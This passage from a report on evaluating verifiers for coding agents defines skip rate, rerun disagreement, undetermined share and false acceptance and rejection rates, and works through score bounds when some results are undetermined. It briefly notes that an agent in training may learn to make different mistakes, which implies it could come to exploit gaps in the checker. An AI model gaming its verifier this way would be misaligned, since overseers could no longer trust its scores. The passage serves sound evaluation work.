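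| Figure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Skip rate | Required checks that did not run, divided by all required checks |
| Rerun disagreement | Patches with different verdicts across runs, divided by all patches rerun |
| Undetermined share | Undetermined verdicts, divided by all submissions |
| False acceptance rate | Incorrect patches accepted, divided by all incorrect patches |
| False rejection rate | Correct patches rejected, divided by all correct patches |

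Rerun disagreement means little unless readers know how many runs there were and whether they used the same machine. Where possible, results should list the skip rate and undetermined share separately for correct and incorrect patches, because a low overall rate can hide skips that occur mainly on broken code.

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring error rates on the trained agent's own work at both the start and end of training, because the agent may learn to make different mistakes. They also ask for uncertainty intervals. For the most informative check in Xu's study, the 95% interval for J ran from 0.16 to 0.28.

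The records behind these figures should include the result of every check and the reason for every rejection. In Xu's system, 32.5% of the AI judge's rejections listed no problem, so nobody could tell from the record why those builds had failed.

A benchmark can also report how much undetermined results might change an agent's score. If an agent solves 300 of 500 tasks, fails 180 and has 20 undetermined results, its score is between 60% and 64%. Leaving out the 20 tasks gives 62.5%, but reporting only that figure would hide the uncertainty. Another agent that scores 63% with no undetermined results could rank above or below it.
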